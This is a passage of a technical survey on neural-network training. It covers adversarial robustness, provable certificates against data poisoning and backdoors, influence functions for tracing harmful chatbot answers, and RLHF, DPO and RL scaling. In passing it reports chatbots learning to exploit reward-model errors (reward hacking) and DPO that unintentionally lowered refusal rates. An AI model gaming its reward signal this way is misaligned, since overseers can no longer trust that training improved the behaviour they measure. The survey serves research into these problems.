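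Long adversarial training can make a deep network less robust to attacks on new images. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy under attack on new images peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the peak came about halfway through a 200-epoch run. Accuracy under attack then fell by several percentage points while the training loss kept improving. Stopping at the peak gave about as much improvement as almost any of the more elaborate methods others had proposed.

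Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported the opposite trend in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*. Their networks became robust to adversarial examples long after fitting the training data, and sometimes long after becoming accurate on new data. They call this delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of training. In adversarial training, a network becomes fairly robust early on, but with further training it memorizes the worst-case versions of its training images, which helps little with new images. A network in ordinary training has little robustness to lose, and later training can still smooth its function around the examples.

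Ordinary training can also reduce robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use the NTK to split the predictions of infinitely wide networks into components that the networks learn at different speeds. The components that were robust to attack were mostly those learned quickly, while slower ones added accuracy but reduced robustness.

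A linear model with two features shows how this can happen. The first feature equals the label for 90% of inputs and minus the label for the rest, and the second always equals 0.1 times the label. The model's weights start at zero and follow gradient flow on half the average squared error, with unlimited data.

| Training time t | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy if an attacker can change each feature by 0.2 |
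|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.78, 0.24) | 90% | 90% |
| 2,000 | (0.00, 9.99) | 100% | 0% |

The second feature is perfectly reliable but tiny, so the model eventually gives it a very large weight, which the attacker can exploit. Longer training can therefore help or hurt robustness, depending on what the model learns last. In the two-neuron network, robustness improves because late training only moves the boundary towards the middle.

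Tsilivis and Kempe also measured the kernel of ordinary finite networks during adversarial training. The kernel changed faster than in standard training and gave more weight to robust components, and the networks then settled into the kernel regime much earlier. Adversarial training also differed from standard training in Feng and Paudice's experiments, where the sharpness rose at first and then fell well below 2/η. An account of late training based on the edge of stability may therefore not apply to adversarial training.

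None of these results gives a stopping time in advance, so a developer has to compare checkpoints by their accuracy under attack on held-out inputs. Ordinary held-out accuracy is a poor substitute because in the two-feature model it rises while robustness disappears.

### Certificates from the infinite-width limit

Proving that a model withstands poisoning is harder than proving that it withstands changed inputs, because every change to the training data produces a different trained model. A direct proof would have to work out the result of training on every training set the attacker could create. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) used the NTK to make this manageable in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*.

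They train networks with the loss max(0, 1 − m) and an l2 penalty on the last layer. In the infinite-width limit, the trained network is equivalent to a support vector machine, a classifier whose output is

f(x) = Σ yᵢaᵢK(x, xᵢ), with 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ C

where K is the NTK, yᵢ are the training labels, and C sets how strongly the loss counts against the penalty. Training only has to find the coefficients aᵢ. This is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly, and no simulation of training is necessary. The attacker's changes to the inputs enter only through K.

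The budget puts a lower and an upper bound on each entry of K. Gosch and colleagues let every product of a coefficient and a kernel entry vary within the range these bounds allow. They use yes-or-no variables to record whether each coefficient is at 0, at C or in between. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. If the original prediction is positive, they solve for the lowest output any allowed attack could cause, and they certify the prediction if this output is above zero.

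Suppose there are two training examples, one positive and one negative, and C is so small that every coefficient equals C. The test input's kernel value is 3 with the positive example and 1 with the negative one, so the output is C(3 − 1) = 2C. If the attacker can change each kernel value by at most 0.5, the worst-case output is C(2.5 − 1.5) = C, which is still positive, so the prediction is certified. If each value can change by 1, the worst-case output is zero and the certificate fails.

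The bounds allow some combinations of kernel values that no real attack could produce, so the method can fail to certify a robust prediction. But for the infinitely wide network, it never certifies a vulnerable one. In tests, the certificates were close to the best possible for small attack budgets and looser for large ones.

Gosch and colleagues applied the method mainly to graph neural networks, which classify each node in a network using its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. One dataset consists of scientific papers linked by citations, with each abstract represented by 384 numbers. The budget limits how many nodes the attacker may change, from 1% to 100% of those open to attack, and how much the attacker may change each one. The certificate covers changes to features, including backdoors, but not changes to labels or links.

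The main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It stayed above zero even when the attacker could slightly change every labelled node. When the attacker could change labelled nodes, every graph network had higher certified accuracy than a plain network that ignored the links.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues later certified robustness to changed labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). Changing labels doesn't affect the kernel, so its values are known exactly and the certificate no longer needs loose bounds on them.

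The main practical limit is the number of labelled examples. With m labelled examples, the program for feature attacks has (m + 1)² + 5m variables, of which 2m are binary. The two-class test on papers used 20 labelled nodes, so it had 541 variables. With 1,000 labelled examples there would be about a million variables, 2,000 of them binary, and solving time can grow very quickly with the number of binary variables.

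### What remains true for a finite network

The guarantee is exact only at infinite width. If the narrowest hidden layer has h neurons, the finite network's output differs from the support vector machine's by at most order

log h / √h

with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. Gosch and colleagues therefore describe the certificate as a high-probability guarantee for sufficiently wide networks. If the unknown constant in the bound were 1, the difference could be 0.22 at width 1,000 and 0.09 at width 10,000.

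For a finite network, the worst-case output must therefore exceed this difference, not just zero. With the same constant, a worst-case output of 0.05 would be safe only at widths above about 46,000. The bound must also hold for every training set the attacker could create, since each one leads to a different network.

Gosch and colleagues used the infinite-width support vector machine in all their experiments, so the certified accuracies they report don't measure the size of the actual gap. To estimate it, a developer could train finite networks on clean and modified data and compare their outputs with the machine's. This could reveal a large gap, but it couldn't prove that the gap is small for every possible attack.

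The certificate also depends on how the network was trained. The equivalence assumes NTK scaling, so it doesn't cover networks trained with μP, whatever their width. It also assumes convergence, because the program uses the conditions that hold at the end of training. A developer who stops early to keep a more robust checkpoint therefore loses the certificate.

A developer who needs the guarantee can avoid these problems by deploying the support vector machine itself, for which the certificate holds with certainty. This could suit a small monitor trained on a few dozen labelled examples, if an ordinary kernel classifier is accurate enough.

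## Do influence functions work on models that have not converged?

A poisoning certificate covers every change an attacker could make to the training data. Developers often ask a narrower question, such as which training examples led a chatbot to give a particular harmful answer. The direct test is to remove one document at a time, retrain the model, and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

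Anthropic first applied influence functions to pretrained models and named fine-tuning as the next step, because alignment methods depend on fine-tuning and it could have surprising consequences. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses influence estimates to modulate emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly.

### The classical formula

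Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i and qᵢ its example weight, so that L = (1/n) Σ qᵢℓᵢ, with every qᵢ equal to 1. Removing example j means lowering qⱼ from 1 to 0. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero:

Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0

If qⱼ changes slightly, θ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to qⱼ gives

∇ℓⱼ + nH dθ/dqⱼ = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes the curvature in every direction. Solving for dθ/dqⱼ and extrapolating to a change of −1 gives

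change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ

The effect on any quantity f, such as the loss on the harmful answer, is the dot product of ∇f with this change.

The first equation holds only if training has converged. Inverting H requires some curvature in every direction, and the two-weight model has none along (1, −1). The formula describes how the current minimum moves, so it predicts the result of retraining only if retraining would end at the same minimum. Logistic regression with an l2 penalty meets all three conditions, but neural networks usually meet none.

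### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its loss on example i is ½(θ − yᵢ)². Ninety-nine examples have y = 1 and one has y = 101. The average loss has a curvature of 1 and its minimum is at the mean, which is 2. Without the unusual example, the minimum is at 1, so removing it changes θ by −1. The influence function formula estimates this change as (2 − 101)/100 = −0.99.

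The table shows what happens if gradient descent starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01 and stops early. The true effect comes from retraining on the other 99 examples for the same number of steps.

| Steps | θ | True effect of removal | Classical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | −0.096 | −1.01 |
| 100 | 1.27 | −0.63 | −1.00 |
| 500 | 1.99 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

The formula always gives roughly the effect the example would have at convergence. After ten steps, the training data has barely affected the model, so the formula's estimate is about ten times too high.

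### What the formula estimates in neural networks

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compares the formula's predictions with the results of retraining after deleting single examples. For five kinds of network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was between −0.08 and 0.12, close to chance.

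The formula was much better at predicting a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one starts from the trained weights and raises the loss on the chosen example, with penalties for changing the model's other predictions or moving its weights far. This measures how the existing model would change if it fitted one example slightly worse and otherwise stayed as similar as possible. Because the penalty compares the model with its own current predictions, the trained weights count as a minimum even if training stopped early. Across the same five networks, the Pearson correlation between the formula and the PBRF was 0.81 to 0.99.

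Three things caused most of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining. Retraining starts from fresh weights, the networks had not converged, and in practice the formula includes damping, a small constant added to the curvature in every direction so that H can be inverted. For a small transformer trained on text for ten epochs, the lack of convergence contributed most. The linear approximation and numerical errors contributed much less.

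Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for deciding which documents to delete before a new training run, because it can identify documents that the current model is sensitive to, but a model trained without them might still learn the same behaviour from others.

### Following the effect through training

Unrolled differentiation drops the assumption of convergence by tracking an example's effect through the actual run. Let r(k) be the estimated change in the weights at step k if example j had been left out. With plain gradient descent on batches of size B,

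r(k+1) = (I − ηH) r(k) + (η/B) ∇ℓⱼ(θ(k))

where H is now the Hessian on the current batch, and the last term appears only when example j is in that batch. The first term carries earlier effects forward, and they fade fastest in directions with high curvature. The estimate therefore depends on when the model saw the example and how long it trained afterwards.

The usual way to compute this requires storing the weights from every step. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, needs only a handful of checkpoints. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature λ, the classical formula multiplies an example's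 gradient by 1/λ. For a segment of K steps, SOURCE multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−ηKλ))/λ

In the one-parameter example, this gives −0.096 after 10 steps and −0.63 after 100, the same as the true effects to two digits.

With one parameter, stopping early scales every example's effect by about the same factor, so the classical formula would still rank the examples correctly, but with many parameters the ranking can change. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, both the classical formula and SOURCE multiply an example's gradient by about 1 in a direction with curvature 1. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the classical formula multiplies it by 1,000 and SOURCE by about 10. The classical formula therefore overstates the effect of examples that act mainly along such flat directions about 100 times.

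Damping can correct most of this. If the constant added to the curvature is 1/(ηK), or 0.1 here, the formula multiplies by 9.9 in the flat direction. Wu and colleagues compared early stopping with an l2 penalty of the same strength, 1/(ηK). So although researchers often add damping only to make the calculation stable, it can also represent a limited training time.

SOURCE can also handle training in stages. Each later segment multiplies an earlier effect by e^(−ηKλ), so fine-tuning erases a pretraining document's effect in high-curvature directions and preserves most of it in flat ones. The classical formula cannot separate the stages.

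To test SOURCE, its developers removed random groups of training examples, retrained, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a network trained close to convergence on images of clothing, SOURCE scored 0.46 and influence functions scored 0.30. The developers then trained networks for only three epochs on data in which 30% of the labels or targets were corrupted. SOURCE did best on these networks, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients at several checkpoints. SOURCE also did well when networks were trained on one dataset and then another, and the task was to trace their final behaviour back to the first. In both the three-epoch and two-dataset tests, SOURCE with a single training run typically beat the other methods averaged over ten runs.

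For linear models, the segment-based method's advantage over influence functions shrank with longer training, as the formulas predict. The method is harder to apply to the pretraining of a large transformer, because the curvature can change drastically within a segment. Using more segments would help but would take more compute.

### A limit theorem for influence functions

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give the classical formula a new justification. Training twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random. The paper therefore defines an example's influence as the change that removing it makes to the whole distribution of trained models. An example might leave the average prediction almost unchanged but make predictions vary much more between runs.

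They proved that, as training time goes to infinity, the estimate from unrolled differentiation converges to the classical formula, except for a component in directions where the loss has zero curvature. The formula therefore no longer requires the loss to have a unique minimum. A researcher can approximate the distribution of models trained without a given example by training several models on all the data and shifting each model's parameters by the amount the formula gives.

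The proof makes these assumptions:

- Training uses stochastic gradient descent, with batches drawn independently from a fixed dataset.
- The learning rate falls to zero slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. A rate proportional to 1/t meets both conditions.
- The loss is smooth, and both the weights and the estimated effect stay bounded.
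- The weights converge to a local minimum, and gradient flow near the minima converges quickly enough.
- At the minima, the removed example's gradient has no component in flat directions, and curvatures that are not zero stay above some positive value.

The two-weight model meets the condition on flat directions because its gradients have no component along (1, −1). At a saddle point, the estimated effect would diverge. In an experiment on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The component in flat directions made almost no difference to the predictions.

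Language-model pretraining does not meet the main assumptions. The model is trained with Adam, on most text only about once, and training stops well before the weights settle. Fine-tuning for many epochs on a small dataset comes closer to meeting them, but typical runs are short. So the theorem removes the objection that neural networks have many minima, but not the objection that large models have not converged.

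The distributional view also suggests that tests based on deleting one example may have been too harsh. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution very little, and random differences between runs can hide the change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common methods could closely approximate the distribution after a single deletion. Some of the near-zero correlations from 2022 may therefore come from noise in retraining, although this would not explain why convergence mattered so much for the small transformer.

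### Better inverse-Hessian products

Even at convergence, H is too large to invert directly. One method, EKFAC, approximates H layer by layer, which takes little compute but leaves an error that more compute cannot remove. Another method repeats a simple update that converges to the right answer but can take thousands of iterations. That update is gradient descent on a quadratic loss, so stopping it early makes little progress along flat directions, just as stopping training early does.

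*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, an iterative method that uses the EKFAC approximation to rescale its updates, so a few hundred iterations are enough. Influence functions computed with ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 using EKFAC alone. The low-curvature directions were essential for good estimates.

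So some of the apparent failures of influence functions came from inaccurate estimates of the inverse Hessian. A more accurate estimate doesn't remove the classical formula's assumption that the model has converged, but ASTRA can also improve the calculations inside SOURCE, which doesn't make that assumption.

### Results on language models

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made exact unrolling practical for much larger models. The method predicts how different training data would have changed one specific model, with its initial weights and batch order held fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, then repeated the fine-tuning with a random 1% of the data removed each time. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

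MAGIC requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in the example weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training routines must be modified to meet this condition. MAGIC can also require too much compute. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one calculation takes about as much compute as the training run. That calculation can estimate the effect of removing any set of examples, but a developer needs a separate one for each answer they want to trace.

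Other unrolling methods often assume plain gradient descent even when the model was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that this mismatch was a major source of error. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method reached 0.67 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ but only 0.28 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example.

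Even exact differentiation can fail on long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to the whole training run of an 86-million-parameter model that learned arithmetic from scratch. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, or by a factor of at least 10⁵² over 30,518 steps, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only about 0.2, not distinguishable from chance.

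One possible reason is that the factor I − ηH in the unrolling equation amplifies a disturbance in any direction where the curvature is negative or above 2/η, and networks often train close to that upper threshold. A tiny change to the data early in a run may then lead to a very different model, which no linear estimate can predict.

The method worked much better over shorter stretches of training. In four 100-step windows from the training of a 152-million-parameter model, the typical LDS was at least 0.86. The rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with other random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, but patterns across types of data did. For example, worked examples of arithmetic were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the team deleted all of these examples and trained for eight more epochs, the model solved none of 200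 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same amount of data at random.

An accurate estimate of the effect of removing training examples can still give a misleading explanation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether three approximate methods ranked those sentences as influential. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the construction or fact. The paper also summarizes earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

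A developer tracing a harmful answer should therefore treat a highly ranked document as a lead to test. To test it, the developer can go back to a checkpoint shortly before the behaviour appeared, remove the suspected type of data, and retrain for a short stretch with several random seeds. A second set of runs, with an equal amount of other data removed, would show whether the suspected type matters.

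## Does preference training reach the optimum its derivation assumes?

A developer who finds that a chatbot gives harmful answers can train it further on people's judgments of which answers are better. In a widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers with higher predicted rewards. The derivations behind RLHF and its main alternative describe the model at the optimum, but developers usually train for only a few epochs.

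### The optimum of the penalized objective

The usual reward model assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

where r is an answer's reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time.

For each prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability after training. RLHF maximizes

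average of r(y) − β KL(p, p₀)

where KL(p, p₀) is the average of log(p/p₀), and both averages are over the trained model's answers. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost of strength β for moving away from the starting model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The best possible model is

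p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β KL(p, p*)

Z does not depend on p, and KL(p, p*) is positive unless p equals p*, so p* is the maximum.

At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another are e^(gap/β) times their starting odds, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. A harmful answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time would then appear about once in 2.2 million responses.

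### How DPO skips the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula in the other direction. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Let h be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is then

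log(1 + e^(−βh))

This is the logistic loss with βh in place of m. A developer can minimize it on the comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the comparisons are plentiful and cover all the answers, and the network can represent p*.

### Reinforcement learning is slow when good answers are rare

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, and there is no penalty. Let z be the log-odds of the better answer and p its probability, which is also the average reward. If training adjusts z directly, gradient flow gives

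dz/dt = p(1 − p)

If the better answer starts with log-odds z = −s, it reaches a probability of 1/2 at time 2s + e^s − e^(−s). Supervised training on the better answer, with the loss −log p, gives dz/dt = 1 − p and reaches the same probability at time s + 1 − e^(−s), which is sooner.

| Starting log-odds | Starting probability | Time with reinforcement learning | Time with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
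| −2 | 12% | 11 | 3 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 158 | 6 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 11 |

Reinforcement learning is slower because it strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. In the last row, the better answer still has a probability of 0.05% at time 20,000, so the average reward looks flat for most of the run. A penalty of β = 0.05 raises the total time to about 23,000, even though the optimum under that penalty almost always gives the better answer. These figures assume exact gradients. With sampling, the model would at first produce the better answer only once in about 22,000 attempts.

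Removing a rare harmful answer is slow for the same reason. Even without the penalty slowing it, reducing the harmful answer from 1% to one in 2.2 million would take about 2.2 million time units. After 10,000 units, its probability would still be about one in 10,000. A time unit doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps in a real network, where answers share weights, but the example shows how far a finite run can be from the optimum.

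When there are more than two possible answers, training can first move the model towards a wrong one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a case with three answers, where the worst starts with a probability of 94%. If the best starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the model is close to the optimum after 100 iterations. If those two probabilities are swapped, the model first drifts towards the second-best answer and needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs sequences of decisions in which the score of the best action keeps falling during the first stage of training.

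*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proves a general version of the two-answer result. For any prompt, the size of the gradient is at most proportional to the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. If nearly all the answers a model is likely to give are equally bad, the standard deviation is close to zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to training. Adam doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which such prompts still add almost nothing.

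To rule out poor sampling as the cause, the team trained small classifiers whose gradients they could compute exactly. They first taught each network wrong labels for some examples, then rewarded it for the right ones. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

On NarrativeQA, a task of answering questions about a text, reinforcement learning alone reached an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when it followed a supervised phase. Raising the learning rate and sampling more randomly did not help. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps, still led to 96% of the final reward that the full phase gave. But a supervised phase requires someone who can supply good answers, which is harder in methods such as debate, where a model may never try the winning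 argument.

### Accurate reward models can make training slow

The spread of rewards depends on the reward model as well as the chatbot. Two years later, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the starting model's answers. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. It ignores how far apart the scores are. In the two-answer example, cutting the reward gap from 1 to 0.01 leaves accuracy at 100% and makes training 100 times slower. Rescaling all the rewards would fix that case, but not one in which the large gaps are between answers the chatbot almost never gives.

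The main experiment used a large existing reward model in place of human judgment as the "true" reward. The team trained five reward models on its rankings, varying how many of the compared answers came from the chatbot, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth reward function by shrinking the differences between the answers' true rewards without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale and trained the chatbot with each for six epochs. The table shows four of the reward functions.

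| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the chatbot's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but these correlations are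 all based on only a handful of reward functions.

This advantage holds only for short runs. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the chatbot learned to exploit the reward model's errors. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one that led to the highest true reward depended on the chatbot. A developer can estimate the variance before training by scoring a sample of the chatbot's own answers.

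### DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

DPO avoids the flat start, because at h = 0 its gradient doesn't depend on how likely the answers are. But its loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so both answers can become less likely while the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability.

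For example, suppose a model answers "No" with probability 85%, "Never" with 10% and "Yes" with 5%. A single internal feature affects their scores with weights of 1, 2 and −1, since "Never" is a stronger negative than "No". DPO training to prefer "No" over "Never" lowers the feature, because that reduces the score of "Never" faster than the score of "No". Lowering it by 2 raises the odds of "No" against "Never" from 8.5 to 1 to 63 to 1, as intended. But the model now answers "No" with probability 24%, "Never" with 0.4% and "Yes" with 76%.

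Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. The effect was harmless when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", because most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

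The team then tried to use DPO to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often. The chatbots already refused most of them, so for over 70% of the prompts both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. Training instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drop was similar on prompts the models had not seen. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fall sharply on test data.

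Longer training would not fix this. The comparisons determine the ratio between the probabilities of two refusals but do not constrain the probability of a third answer that complies with the request. Many models therefore fit the comparisons equally well, and the network's features determine which one training finds, as with other forms of implicit bias.

Razin and colleagues' gradient-flow analysis suggests that displacement is worst when the network represents the two answers similarly. To score this similarity, they sum the network's internal activations over each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest scores, adjusted for answer length, raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding supervised training on the preferred answers also prevented refusal rates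 from dropping, but raised them less.

### When the penalty stops holding

DPO has another problem when comparisons are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if people always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The optimum then gives the other answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Unanimous comparisons are common in small datasets. If 80% of people would prefer an answer but only one person has compared the pair, the observed preference is 100%.

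How far this goes in practice depends on when training stops. For a single comparison and a single logit, gradient flow on the DPO loss gives

βh + e^(βh) − 1 = β²t

If 80% of people prefer the answer and β = 0.1, the correct optimum is h = log(4)/0.1, or about 14. During training, h passes this value at about t = 440 and reaches 46 by t = 10,000. It keeps growing after that, though only logarithmically, and a larger β slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

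Early stopping can limit the damage, but choosing when to stop requires knowing how strong the true preference is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust here because developers regularize the reward model and don't fit it perfectly, which keeps its rewards finite and so protects the final model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss that is minimized at h = 1/(2β), or 5 for β = 0.1, even when everyone prefers the same answer. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that this keeps the model close to its starting point, while minimizing the DPO loss does not. But IPO still constrains only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, and Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with it too. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) concludes that DPO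 needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that a large β limits how much DPO can improve the model. It proposes a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

### The ceiling of a method and its speed

For reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, researchers can measure how performance grows with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They fitted the share of held-out problems solved, R, with

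R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^B)

where C is compute and R₀ the starting performance. A is the ceiling that a method approaches. C₀ is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply it rises.

The ranking of two methods can reverse as compute grows. In this invented example, both start at 0.30 with B = 1.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.50, half the gain at 1,000 | Ceiling 0.60, half the gain at 3,000 |
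|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in real runs. Small batches did better at low compute but large batches reached a higher ceiling, and the same was true of short and long limits on answer length. Higher numerical precision in the final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while many popular refinements mainly changed how fast runs approached the ceiling. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had adopted their other improvements, so the ceiling depends on the whole training recipe rather than on one component.

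These ceilings are below the optimum of the training objective. The recipe has no KL penalty, so the optimal model would solve every problem that has a reachable solution. One obstacle is the lack of reward variance that Razin and colleagues described. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 of its attempts fail 85% of the time, and the problem then contributes no gradient. Khatri and colleagues excluded such problems when averaging over a batch, which raised the ceiling.

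A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run predicted its performance up to 100,000. Three repeated runs gave an uncertainty of about 0.02 in the ceiling. However, the fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and short runs give little information about the ceiling. For example, with B = 1, a curve with a possible gain of 0.3 and C₀ = 10,000 and one with a possible gain of 0.6 and C₀ = 20,000 both predict an improvement of about 0.03 after 1,000 GPU-hours, but they predict 0.27 and 0.50 after 100,000. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a straight line in log compute instead, because its runs did not determine the ceiling well.

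In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the straight line and the curve with a ceiling to 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the curve with a ceiling predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

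How well results can be predicted also depends on the measure. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results in two video-game environments at up to 100 times more compute. It found Elo scores, which rate players relative to one another, much more predictable than average game scores.

### A small penalty and no penalty

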